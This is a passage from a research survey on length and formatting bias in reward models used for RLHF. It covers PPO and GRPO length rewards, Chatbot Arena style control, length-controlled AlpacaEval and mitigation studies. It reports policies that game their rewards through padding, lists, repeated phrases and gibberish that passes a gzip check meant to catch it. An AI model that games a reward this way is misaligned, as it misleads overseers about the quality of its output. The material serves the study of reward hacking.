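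PPO has a clear lead only at the fixed target of 100 tokens, with 100 percent against 69.1 percent for fine-tuning with a worked example. A more natural comparison there would be a model fine-tuned only on answers of about 100 tokens, since it is also trained on where those answers end. Fan and colleagues describe this method but give no result for it at the fixed target.

They also tried a less abrupt reward, the probability of the end-of-text token. This probability changes smoothly, so a policy can earn reward for becoming more likely to stop in the right place. In a preliminary run with the 100-token target, this reward increased the number of valid outputs by 5 percent over the base model, a much smaller gain than PPO achieved with the all-or-nothing rule.

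### Unreadable text and the gzip check

With prolonged training, the policy tended to produce streams of unintelligible characters, some of which still had the required length. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the reward's discontinuity, which they think makes PPO unstable and causes it to converge too early. A sudden jump between 0 and 1 does give a noisy signal, but Mukherjee's GRPO run used a reward that changed with every character and still ended in random digits, so this kind of failure can happen without a discontinuous reward. Both rewards ignored whether the text made sense. Fan and colleagues do not report a KL coefficient, so it is unclear how strongly training otherwise discouraged unreadable text.

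To detect the problem, they compressed each output with gzip, a common file compression program, and compared the compressed length with the target:

check = 1 if (T − L_gzip) < ê · T, and 0 otherwise,

where ê is a separate tolerance. Here the missing absolute value does no harm, because the check is only meant to catch text that shrinks too much.

Gzip replaces each repeated string with a short pointer to the earlier copy, then gives frequent symbols shorter codes than rare ones. Repeated text therefore shrinks greatly. If the target is 100 characters, one byte each, with a tolerance of 50 percent, the syllable "ha" written fifty times fails. It compresses to about 25 bytes, of which 18 are the gzip file's fixed header and trailer, so it falls about 75 bytes below the target when only 50 are allowed.

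A string of 100 characters drawn at random from the 26 lowercase letters and ten digits carries log₂ 36, or about 5.17, bits per character, for a total of about 65 bytes. No lossless program can do better on average, and gzip adds an 18-byte header and trailer, so the compressed string takes up at least about 83 bytes. The difference is at most about 17, so the gibberish passes. A string of 100 random digits, like the text in Mukherjee's run, carries about 42 bytes of information and compresses to at least 60 with the header and trailer, so it passes too.

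Ordinary prose lies between these cases. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a study of machine-written text, found that gzip reduced human text to 54 percent of its size on average and machine text to 59 percent. Random letters and digits stay above 65 percent, so they pass such a check by a wider margin than readable sentences do. A count of repeated word sequences also fails to catch random text. An upper limit on the compressed size would catch some of it, but short passages of prose also compress poorly, so the limit could reject good answers.

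The formula's units are also unclear. The target is in tokens, gzip returns bytes, and most of the outputs were in Chinese, where one character usually takes three bytes. If Fan and colleagues compared bytes directly with tokens, the check was much more lenient than the example above. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by dividing the compressed size by the original size, both in bytes.

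Checking each output separately would also miss the "always A" failure, since "The answer is A" contains little repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) instead joins all of a model's outputs before compressing them, so a thousand copies of the same short answer would compress to a tiny fraction of their original size.

Fan and colleagues used the compressed length mainly to decide whether to continue a run. They also tried to prevent gibberish by changing the reward. When they reduced the reward for one kind of gibberish, the policy switched to another. Adding the compressed length to the reward had no visible effect on training, and the policy ended up writing mostly gibberish and receiving minimal reward.

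Unlike "always A", this last outcome must be a failure of the optimization itself, because a policy that writes nonsense and earns almost nothing is not exploiting its reward. An all-or-nothing rule makes recovery difficult, because once every output gets 0, the reward no longer distinguishes better outputs from worse ones.

### Length control without a measure of quality

The fixed-target runs are decent evidence that the PPO software worked. A score from a simple function changed the policy's behavior in the intended direction at three different targets, which a sign error or a failure to update the weights would have prevented. The paper's abstract also claims that removing the reward model's influence makes training easier. Fan and colleagues did not train the same policy with a reward model, so they could not measure how much easier it became.

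They also did not measure whether the answers were good. A false statement of 100 tokens counted as valid, and so did a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject or a correct answer padded with filler. The answers could therefore have got better, got worse or stayed the same while reaching 100 percent at the longest target. They checked correctness only in the exam task, where PPO brought no marked improvement.

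They could have made such a comparison, because their length experiments used a dataset in which every question came with a reference answer that they considered at least as good as GPT-4's. Judges could have compared the policy's answers from before and after training with these references, all cut to similar lengths so that length did not influence the verdict.

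## A length-only reward that nearly matched a reward model

Unlike Fan and colleagues' paper, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured whether a length reward improved the answers. They trained one copy of a model with a reward model and another with a length reward, and had simulated judges compare each copy's answers with the starting model's. The length reward did about as well as the reward model.

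### Three datasets and one rule

The policy was Llama-7B, already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of three preference datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions, with labels from people.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from StackExchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.
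- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in a conversation, with no human labels. A language model wrote both replies, and prompt additions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" determined which one counts as worse.

For the length-only runs, they replaced the reward model with

reward = 1 − |len / L − 1|,

where len is the number of tokens in the completion and L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. This is the corrected 20-character rule from TRL on a different scale. On WebGPT, the starting model wrote 100 tokens on average, and an answer of that length earns 0.64. Each further token adds about 0.006 up to the target and subtracts the same amount beyond it.

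The judges came from AlpacaFarm, which simulates human raters. It sends each pair of answers to one of 12 simulated annotators, which run on OpenAI models including GPT-4. Singhal and colleagues tested each policy on 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The table shows how often the judges preferred each method to the starting model, with mean answer length (in tokens) in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
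|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (59) | 50% (203) |
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Longest of eight samples from the starting model | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could easily explain the differences between the reward model and the length reward. But the judges never compared these two policies directly, and both could beat the starting model equally often and still differ in quality.

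### Why longer answers were not enough

Training on the length reward changed something besides length. On WebGPT, the trained policy wrote only 18 tokens more than the starting model, yet won 56 percent of the comparisons. The judges were not simply preferring longer text, because the longest of eight samples did no better than chance on WebGPT and RLCD, even though it was longer than the trained policy's answers.

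On Stack, by contrast, all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and had win rates between 57 and 59 percent. Extra length is enough to explain the whole improvement on that dataset.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference on the other two. Repetitive or degenerate text is improbable under the starting model, so it incurs a large penalty, and the policy has to find more descriptive ways to reach the target. The magnitudes fit this explanation. Lengthening a WebGPT answer from 100 to 156 tokens raises the reward by 0.36. Their KL coefficient was 0.04, forty times Mukherjee's, so the penalty cancels that gain if the divergence over the whole answer reaches 9. Mukherjee's strings of digits had a divergence of about 12.8, which would incur a penalty of 0.51 at this coefficient.

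The KL penalty can't be the whole explanation, though. Under the ideal policy for such a reward, answers of 118 tokens would read like the starting model's answers of that length. PPO must have found a different policy, perhaps because it could not make answers longer without shifting toward kinds of text that tend to be long, such as explanations with several reasons. Singhal and colleagues did not test this. Their control also put the starting model at some disadvantage, because the longest of eight samples is often a rambling outlier, whereas the length reward penalizes text beyond the target. Choosing the sample closest to the target would have better approximated the ideal policy.

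The token limit makes the last row of the table harder to interpret. In training, the limit was 156 tokens on both WebGPT and RLCD. This was also the target length on WebGPT, so a completion cut off at the limit got a perfect score. On RLCD, such a completion scored 0.7, more than the 0.49 for an answer of the original average length. The limit rose to 256 tokens for the evaluation, so answers that would have been cut off in training could continue. This may explain why the RLCD policy without a KL penalty averaged 163 tokens, far above its target of 120.

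The evaluation also sampled from every model with a repetition penalty of 1.2. The penalty may have helped the length-only policies most, by suppressing repetition they had learned to use as filler.

### Comparing answers of similar length

The length-only runs show that the gain in win rate does not require a reward model. To learn how the policy trained on the reward model had raised its score, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in bands 20 tokens wide. They calculated the change in average reward within each band, then averaged these changes, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

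For example, suppose the reward model gives short answers an average of 0 and long answers an average of 1. After training, each average is 0.1 higher. If the share of long answers has also grown from 10 to 90 percent, the overall average has risen from 0.1 to 1.0. Only 0.1 of that 0.9 increase, or 11 percent, came from better scores at the same length, and the rest came from writing more long answers.

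In the actual runs, 2 percent of the gain on WebGPT came from something other than length, compared with 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. On Stack, the starting model already wrote answers close to the token limit, so it had less to gain from writing more.

The WebGPT figure is less precise than it looks because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, which left little data to compare. Singhal and colleagues repeated the comparison with a KL coefficient of 0.12, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15 percent on WebGPT, 19 percent on RLCD and 57 percent on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on the first two datasets.

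A gain that comes with length may be real, since a longer answer can contain more information. One WebGPT question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training with the reward model, the policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then discussed the other options for most of a long paragraph. The band analysis can't distinguish the benefit of such an explanation from the effect of padding.

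### Attempts to remove the length effect

Singhal and colleagues tried to stop the growth in length by changing the PPO stage. One attempt added a length penalty to the learned reward:

R′ = R + (1 − len / N) · σ,

where N is roughly the starting model's average length and σ is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed to converge, meaning that the reward did not rise. Several variants failed in the same way. Only the RLCD run succeeded. It shortened answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but the judges preferred them to those of ordinary PPO in only 44 percent of cases.

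These failures make sense if length was the main source of reward. A penalty that cancels the benefit of longer answers leaves the policy with little else to improve, especially on WebGPT. The penalty's strength also depends on how much the rewards vary, not on how closely they follow length, so it can easily be too strong or too weak.

The other changes to PPO were no more successful. Tripling the KL coefficient shortened WebGPT answers from 230 to 120 tokens, but the judges preferred its answers to ordinary PPO's only 43 to 45 percent of the time across the three datasets. Excluding long outputs from training worked only on WebGPT. Rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation gave WebGPT answers of 128 tokens with a 49 percent win rate, but did worse on the other two datasets. In every run that converged, the answers were still longer than the starting model's.

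The remaining remedies changed the data used to train the reward model. The table shows the share of preference pairs each version ranked correctly and, in brackets, the average correlation between reward and length among eight completions of the same prompt.

| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 55.7% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Standard reward model | 61.5% (0.72) | 80% (0.67) | 70% (0.55) |
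| Balance the data by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 73.1% (0.62) | 61.9% (−0.09) |
| Train on low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% (0.67) | 77.2% (0.57) | 59.5% (0.31) |
| Add answers to other prompts as bad examples | 62.5% (0.35) | 80% (0.43) | 72.6% (0.37) |

Balancing the training data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed most of the correlation between length and reward on two datasets, but on WebGPT it left the reward model barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD the correlation survived. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason when they tracked the reward models during training. The models had low confidence on most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. They may therefore have learned to favor length from a small number of easy pairs.

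The balanced reward model for Stack produced the most encouraging result. Its policy's outputs averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57 percent of the time.

### How far the conclusion reaches

The study used simulated judges, not human ones, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may favor length. Human voters can favor it too, so some evaluations now correct for length. A simple preference for longer text could explain the original Stack results, but it can't explain why the longest samples did poorly on WebGPT and RLCD, or why the judges preferred the much shorter answers from the balanced Stack run.

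A more serious objection is that the reward models were weak. On WebGPT, the standard reward model was only about six points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer, so matching it in PPO doesn't show that a length reward could match a strong reward model. Singhal and colleagues also trained larger reward models, with 13 billion parameters, but these were only marginally more accurate.

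This objection is weaker for RLCD, where the reward model ranked 80 percent of pairs correctly and the longer-answer rule only 63 percent. The reward model had clearly learned something besides length, yet its policy did no better with the judges. The reason may be that the dataset pairs normal replies with deliberately unhelpful ones, which a reward model can tell apart by detecting signs of the unhelpful prompt. That ability is of little use in PPO, where the reward model has to distinguish between replies that are all meant to be helpful.

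The effect also depends on what the preference labels measure. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on preferences about harmlessness, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO with that model did not make answers longer, presumably because a short refusal is often the safest reply.

### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate length from the other information in a reward model by giving the model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The model was trained to predict which answer people preferred from the sum of the two. Additional loss terms pushed the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality output not to. Another term kept the weights of the two outputs at right angles, so that they would draw on different information. Reinforcement learning then used only the quality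 output.

They trained it on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written and human-rated conversations. The quality output's rank correlation with length was close to zero, down from 0.42, but it still ranked 69.2 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 70.1 percent for an ordinary reward model.

The quality output still favored longer answers. It was right in 82.4 percent of cases when the preferred answer was the longer one, but in only 45.4 percent when it was the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that the quality output picked the longer answer about 73 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary reward model.

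The low correlation is compatible with this because Chen and colleagues calculated it across answers to different prompts. For example, a factual question might have answers of 10 and 30 tokens, and a request for an essay might have answers of 400 and 600 tokens. If the shorter answer to each prompt scores 4 and the longer one 5, length predicts the higher-scoring answer to both prompts, but the correlation between length and score across all four answers is only 0.22. In reinforcement learning, especially in GRPO, the comparison between answers to the same prompt matters most.

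The resulting policies give better evidence that the method helped. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared those whose responses had similar average lengths, using GPT-4 as the judge on 300 open-ended prompts. At average lengths of about 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained on the quality output beat the best ones trained on an ordinary reward model. Eight college students also preferred them in a study with 60 prompts per comparison. A tunable length penalty also improved the ordinary reward model's results, but by less.

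So a reward model can contribute something that length does not, at least after this kind of training. But Chen and colleagues did not train a policy on length alone, so they did not show how much better their method would do than Singhal and colleagues' baseline.

### Length bias in current reward models

More recent studies have measured how closely reward scores correlate with length, but they have not repeated the length-only PPO run. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset for training language models, analyzes 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The correlation between reward and length across all answers was 0.31. The longest answer received the highest score for 30.8 percent of prompts, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

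Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models more directly. They had a language model answer school mathematics problems with a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a verbose version of the correct answer. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher than the incorrect one.

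| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Llama, 8 billion parameters | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI Llama, 8 billion parameters | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older DeBERTa model behaved much like a length rule. It usually scored the correct answer higher when that answer was much longer than the wrong one, but it could not distinguish them when their lengths were similar. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Few readers would make that choice, even if they disliked the padding.

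In a separate test with 64 candidate answers per prompt, Fein and colleagues found that the within-prompt correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. The standard reward models of Singhal and colleagues had correlations between 0.55 and 0.72. The prompts and policies differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the drop is large. Rewarding longer answers would probably be a much poorer substitute for one of the newer models.

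Across prompts, the correlations were still between 0.27 and 0.61 on RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models. A developer who looked only at these figures might try to correct a bias toward length in a model that already penalizes it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a published correction that estimates and removes the overall trend between reward and length. On one set of prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. But within prompts, all four newer reward models ended up favoring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger correlation than before.

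Fein and colleagues had more success with a correction inside the reward model. They compared its internal activations on verbose and concise answers, found the direction in which the averages differed, and removed the component along that direction before the model calculated its score. The AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose correct answers rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7 to 46.6 percent, which suggests that it had relied almost entirely on length.

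Reward models can also favor surface features other than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks. Discouraging one feature can push the policy toward another, as Lamparth and colleagues found when they used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a length penalty. They took the reward from a current reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Llama model, and subtracted up to 8 points per 100 tokens.

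Unlike most of the penalties Singhal and colleagues tried, this one reduced the average length as intended, from 204 to 170 tokens. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56 to 41 percent. The policy also expressed more confidence in its answers, and that confidence became less predictive of whether they were correct. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

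Runs without the penalty showed no such decline, and Lamparth and colleagues repeated each setting with four random seeds, so the penalty very likely caused the decline. They argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, which makes answers longer and which reward models already tend to score lower. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out a fact before stating it. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

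## How much length and layout sway human votes

Singhal and colleagues found that a length reward did about as well as a reward model, but they relied on simulated judges. A length reward captures part of what people want if they prefer longer answers for their own sake, but if they prefer them only because longer answers tend to say more, a policy can earn the same reward with padding. Much of the evidence on human choices comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

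### Style control

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the same formula that developers use to train reward models, except that each model has one score, whatever it writes. If β_A and β_B are the strengths of two models, the probability that a visitor votes for A's answer is σ(β_A − β_B). In August 2024 the research group behind the site added a term for style. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the probability becomes

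P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z),

where z holds the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and γ holds one coefficient for each. The style-controlled ranking uses only the β values, which estimate how the models would do if their answers had the same length and layout.

For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. Comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while comparing 40 tokens with 20 gives 20/60, or about 0.33. LMSYS then normalized the features to make their coefficients comparable.

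| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalizing a feature means scaling it to a standard deviation of 1, as it usually does, then an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56 percent of the votes when the two models are equally strong and use the same layout. An answer with one standard deviation more lists than its rival, but the same length, wins 51 percent. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters when the regression also includes length, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

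These effects are modest for a single vote, but they changed the ranking considerably.

| Model | No control | Length only | Layout only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Five models shared 6th place before the adjustment, so a small change in estimated strength could move a model several ranks. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout. On a subset of hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with all four controls it stayed 6th overall and gained only one place on hard prompts.

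The site is now called Arena, and its blog still carries the method in 2026. In the blog post *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the same four features as a first version. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to include the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

### Two explanations for one coefficient

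The length coefficient can be positive even when visitors pay no attention to length. Suppose two models are equally strong, but on each question one of them gives a complete answer of 400 tokens and the other leaves out a step and stops at 200. Visitors usually vote for the complete answer, and because the regression doesn't include completeness, the length coefficient picks up its effect. The coefficient would also be positive if both answers were equally complete and visitors preferred longer ones.

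LMSYS acknowledges this problem, citing worked reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. If that is the main source of the coefficient, style control underrates more thorough models. The 2025 extension has the same limitation, since a positive tone may accompany a better answer.

Refusals could also bias the coefficient. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article, looked through votes between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see why the smaller model did so well. It noted GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short and plainly formatted, so when visitors vote against one because it doesn't help them, the regression can attribute part of the loss to length or layout. A model that often refuses can then get a better adjusted rank than it deserves.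 LMSYS suggests that words associated with refusals could be added as a feature, which would help separate the effect of refusing from the effects of length and layout.

Only an experiment that varies length independently of content can show how much length itself sways human votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and layout.

### Win rates at equal length

A few months before style control, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied a similar correction to a language model's verdicts. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also a version of GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They modeled the verdicts as

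P(model wins) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · c_x),

where θ_m and θ_b are the strengths of the model and the baseline, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of d, and c_x is the difficulty of instruction x. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further text. Setting d to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

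To test the length correction, researchers asked the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Without the correction, the baseline GPT-4 model won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own standard answers when it was concise and 64.3 percent when it was detailed. With the correction, it won 41.9 and 51.6 percent. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a concise answer can omit something useful.

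The corrected scores also agreed better with human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with a p-value of 0.07 this could still be chance. The Arena ranking had no style control at the time, so it included any preference its visitors had for longer answers. If GPT-4 and the visitors had favored length equally, correcting only GPT-4's scores should have reduced the agreement. The increase suggests that GPT-4 favored length more than people did.

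*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, a difference of 20 percent. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 picked the winner, the averages were 325 and 239 words, a difference of 36 percent. The two datasets also had different prompts and models, so the change of judge may not fully explain the larger difference in AlpacaEval.

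Dubois and colleagues also showed how a correction for length can go wrong. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7 percent, but the basic length-controlled win rate was 25.9 percent. Nearly all the losses were now short answers, so the regression attributed the losses to a dislike of short answers rather than to a lack of content, and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. Limiting the size of φ_m lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the ordinary one.

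### Changing one feature at a time

To isolate the effect of features such as bold text, Zhang and colleagues collected answers that contained each feature and removed it without changing anything else, making 200 pairs per feature. They then recorded how often GPT-4 and several models trained on preferences favored the version with the feature. An indifferent judge would favor it about half the time, give or take 3.5 percentage points.

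| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained to be less biased | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

The judges shared a strong preference for bold text but otherwise had little in common. The additional training behind OffsetBias targeted other biases and strengthened the preference for lists.

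No people judged these pairs, so the results don't show whether the preferences are mistaken. Zhang and colleagues' only human evidence comes from the Arena votes, where winning answers more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks, as they did when GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4 also chose answers with emojis and links more often, but people did not. The Arena results are correlations in ordinary votes, so they leave the cause as uncertain as the style coefficients do.

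In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people compare controlled pairs of answers. GPT-4o answered 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, rewrote each answer to be longer without changing anything else, then rewrote the longer version to be shorter again. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites, so that both carried any side effects of rewriting. Three paid readers judged each pair and had to explain their choice. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

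A majority of readers chose the longer version in 33.7 percent of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1 percent. The gap was similar for technical jargon, which readers preferred in 20.9 percent of pairs and the reward models in 47.5 percent. The reward models favored versions with structured layout, such as lists, in 89.5 percent of pairs, and readers did so about as often.

The human figure for length needs some caution. It corresponds to 30 of the 89 pairs left after Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and three-way splits, so its standard error is about five points. Readers also often disagreed with each other. On a scale where a unanimous verdict counts as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3, agreement on length averaged 0.719. Three people choosing at random between the two versions would average 0.75, though the option of declaring a tie lowers the observed figure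 somewhat. Readers generally leaned toward the shorter version, but agreed little on which pairs were the exceptions. They agreed more on layout, averaging 0.807.

The layout result has a different weakness. The paper's printed prompt for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably just a mistake in the appendix, but if the experiment used that prompt, many of the supposedly unstructured answers would have kept their lists, and readers would have compared two structured texts.

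The finding on length can be reconciled with Chatbot Arena, where longer answers win more often, if people value the information that tends to come with length and mildly dislike extra words without it. Arena's long answers usually contain more material, whereas GPT-4o had instructions to lengthen the text and change nothing else. The setting could also explain part of the difference, because a paid reader who has to justify a choice may read more closely than a visitor to a free website.

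The results for lists are harder to reconcile, because readers strongly preferred structure in the controlled pairs but the Arena coefficient for lists was close to zero. The Arena regression compares the number of lists in two answers after accounting for length, and in many pairs both answers probably had some. The controlled pairs mostly compared an answer with lists to one in prose. Readers may care whether an answer has a clear structure but not whether it has a few more lists.

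Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with additional training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always the worse one. In a run that targeted length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models' preference for the longer version fell from 60.1 to 45.2 percent, closer to the human readers' 33.7 percent. But after the same treatment for structure, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the readers' majority rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. That change is within the margin of error, but its direction is plausible because the reward models had matched people before the correction.

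### How a slight preference spreads

A mild preference for lists in the reward model can lead a policy to use them in every answer. Suppose the reward model adds a small bonus δ to answers with a list, and a share p of the answers in a GRPO group have one. Relative to the group's average, answers with a list gain (1 − p)δ and the others lose pδ. With a smaller δ, lists spread more slowly, but they still spread until every answer has one, unless a KL penalty or some loss of quality stops this earlier.

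Zhang and colleagues observed a small format bias grow during training. They first trained a reward model on data from which they had removed every answer with a list, and it scored the list answer higher in 51 percent of pairs, close to chance. Adding a few hundred pairs at most, or 0.7 percent of the data, in which the list answer was preferred raised this to 77.5 percent. They then trained policies with reward models that favored bold text and lists, and the policies used both more often. PPO increased them more than a method that learned from a fixed set of answers, because PPO kept scoring new answers as the policy changed.

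Phrases can spread in the same way. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counseling patients and writing short stories. Each task had its own reward model trained on human preferences, which came from clinical psychologists for the counseling task. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. Almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A reward model that scores one text at a time cannot detect repetition across texts.

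Baldo and colleagues' remedy was to add penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent completions with their scores and looked for flaws in the ones that the reward model had favored. It could then write one new penalty in plain English. A smaller model checked every completion against the current list, and the training reward became

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

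A penalty stayed on the list until no completion in the sample triggered it. In the counseling run, the first penalty appeared at step 5, for telling patients what they had realized before they had said so. A penalty for asking several questions at once followed at step 37, and one for conversational filler such as "Okay, so" at step 47. By step 187 there had been 20 penalties, including one for heavy use of dashes.

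Many of the penalties concerned length. In the story run, the model wrote one at step 25 for stories of well over 2,000 words that exceeded what the prompt called for. At step 30 it added one for padding a story with repeated confrontations. The first penalty, which had lapsed, came back at step 45, and at step 50 the model added one for endings that went on after the plot had resolved. These rules set no fixed word limit. Unlike a length reward, they require the checking model to decide whether a story's length suits the prompt.

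When training used the reward model alone, the average counseling score on an outside benchmark, which runs from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. With the penalties, it ended at 3.80. Final story scores, out of 100, were 54.8 without the penalties and 60.5 with them. Language models gave all these scores, so the study doesn't show whether people would agree. The counseling judge also had instructions about length, and the model trained without penalties wrote longer replies, so part of the difference in counseling scores may come directly from those instructions. But two other judge models gave similar results for the same conversations.

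Baldo and colleagues also used the flawed completions to retrain the counseling reward model, with about 15,000 new pairs in which the worse reply triggered a penalty. A policy trained on the new reward model, again with evolving penalties, soon developed other habits. One of the first new penalties was for replies that were too short, such as "Night." at the end of a conversation. The original run had no penalties for brevity.

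### Where a fixed target fits

A fixed length target can match readers' preferences when all the prompts call for answers of about the same length, as with summaries for a space of known size. It can also help when the starting model regularly stops too early and the added text is useful. This may have happened in the WebGPT runs of Singhal and colleagues, where slightly longer answers won more comparisons. Rewarding layout is easier to justify when readers are looking up facts or steps, because the controlled pairs suggest that they like structure when the content is the same. Those pairs came from short, single-sentence questions, so they are weak evidence of what readers want in a letter of condolence or a short story.

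No single length target suits every prompt in a mixed set. Zhang and colleagues give the example of sorting a news headline into one of several categories, where "Arts & Culture" is a complete answer of about three tokens. Under the WebGPT length reward, with its target of 156 tokens, that answer would earn about 0.02, and adding 153 tokens of filler would raise the reward to 1. A lower target would favor answers that are too short when a prompt asks for a detailed explanation.

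Matching human votes is not always enough either. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Readers who don't know the subject can easily see that an answer is short, but they have to check its facts to find the errors.

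## Rewards for tags and boxed answers

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem only after finding it in the text. A completion might mention 12, 15 and 18 before giving 15 as its answer, and the program has to compare the right one with the solution. Developers therefore prompt the policy to mark its final answer, and many add a format reward for doing so.

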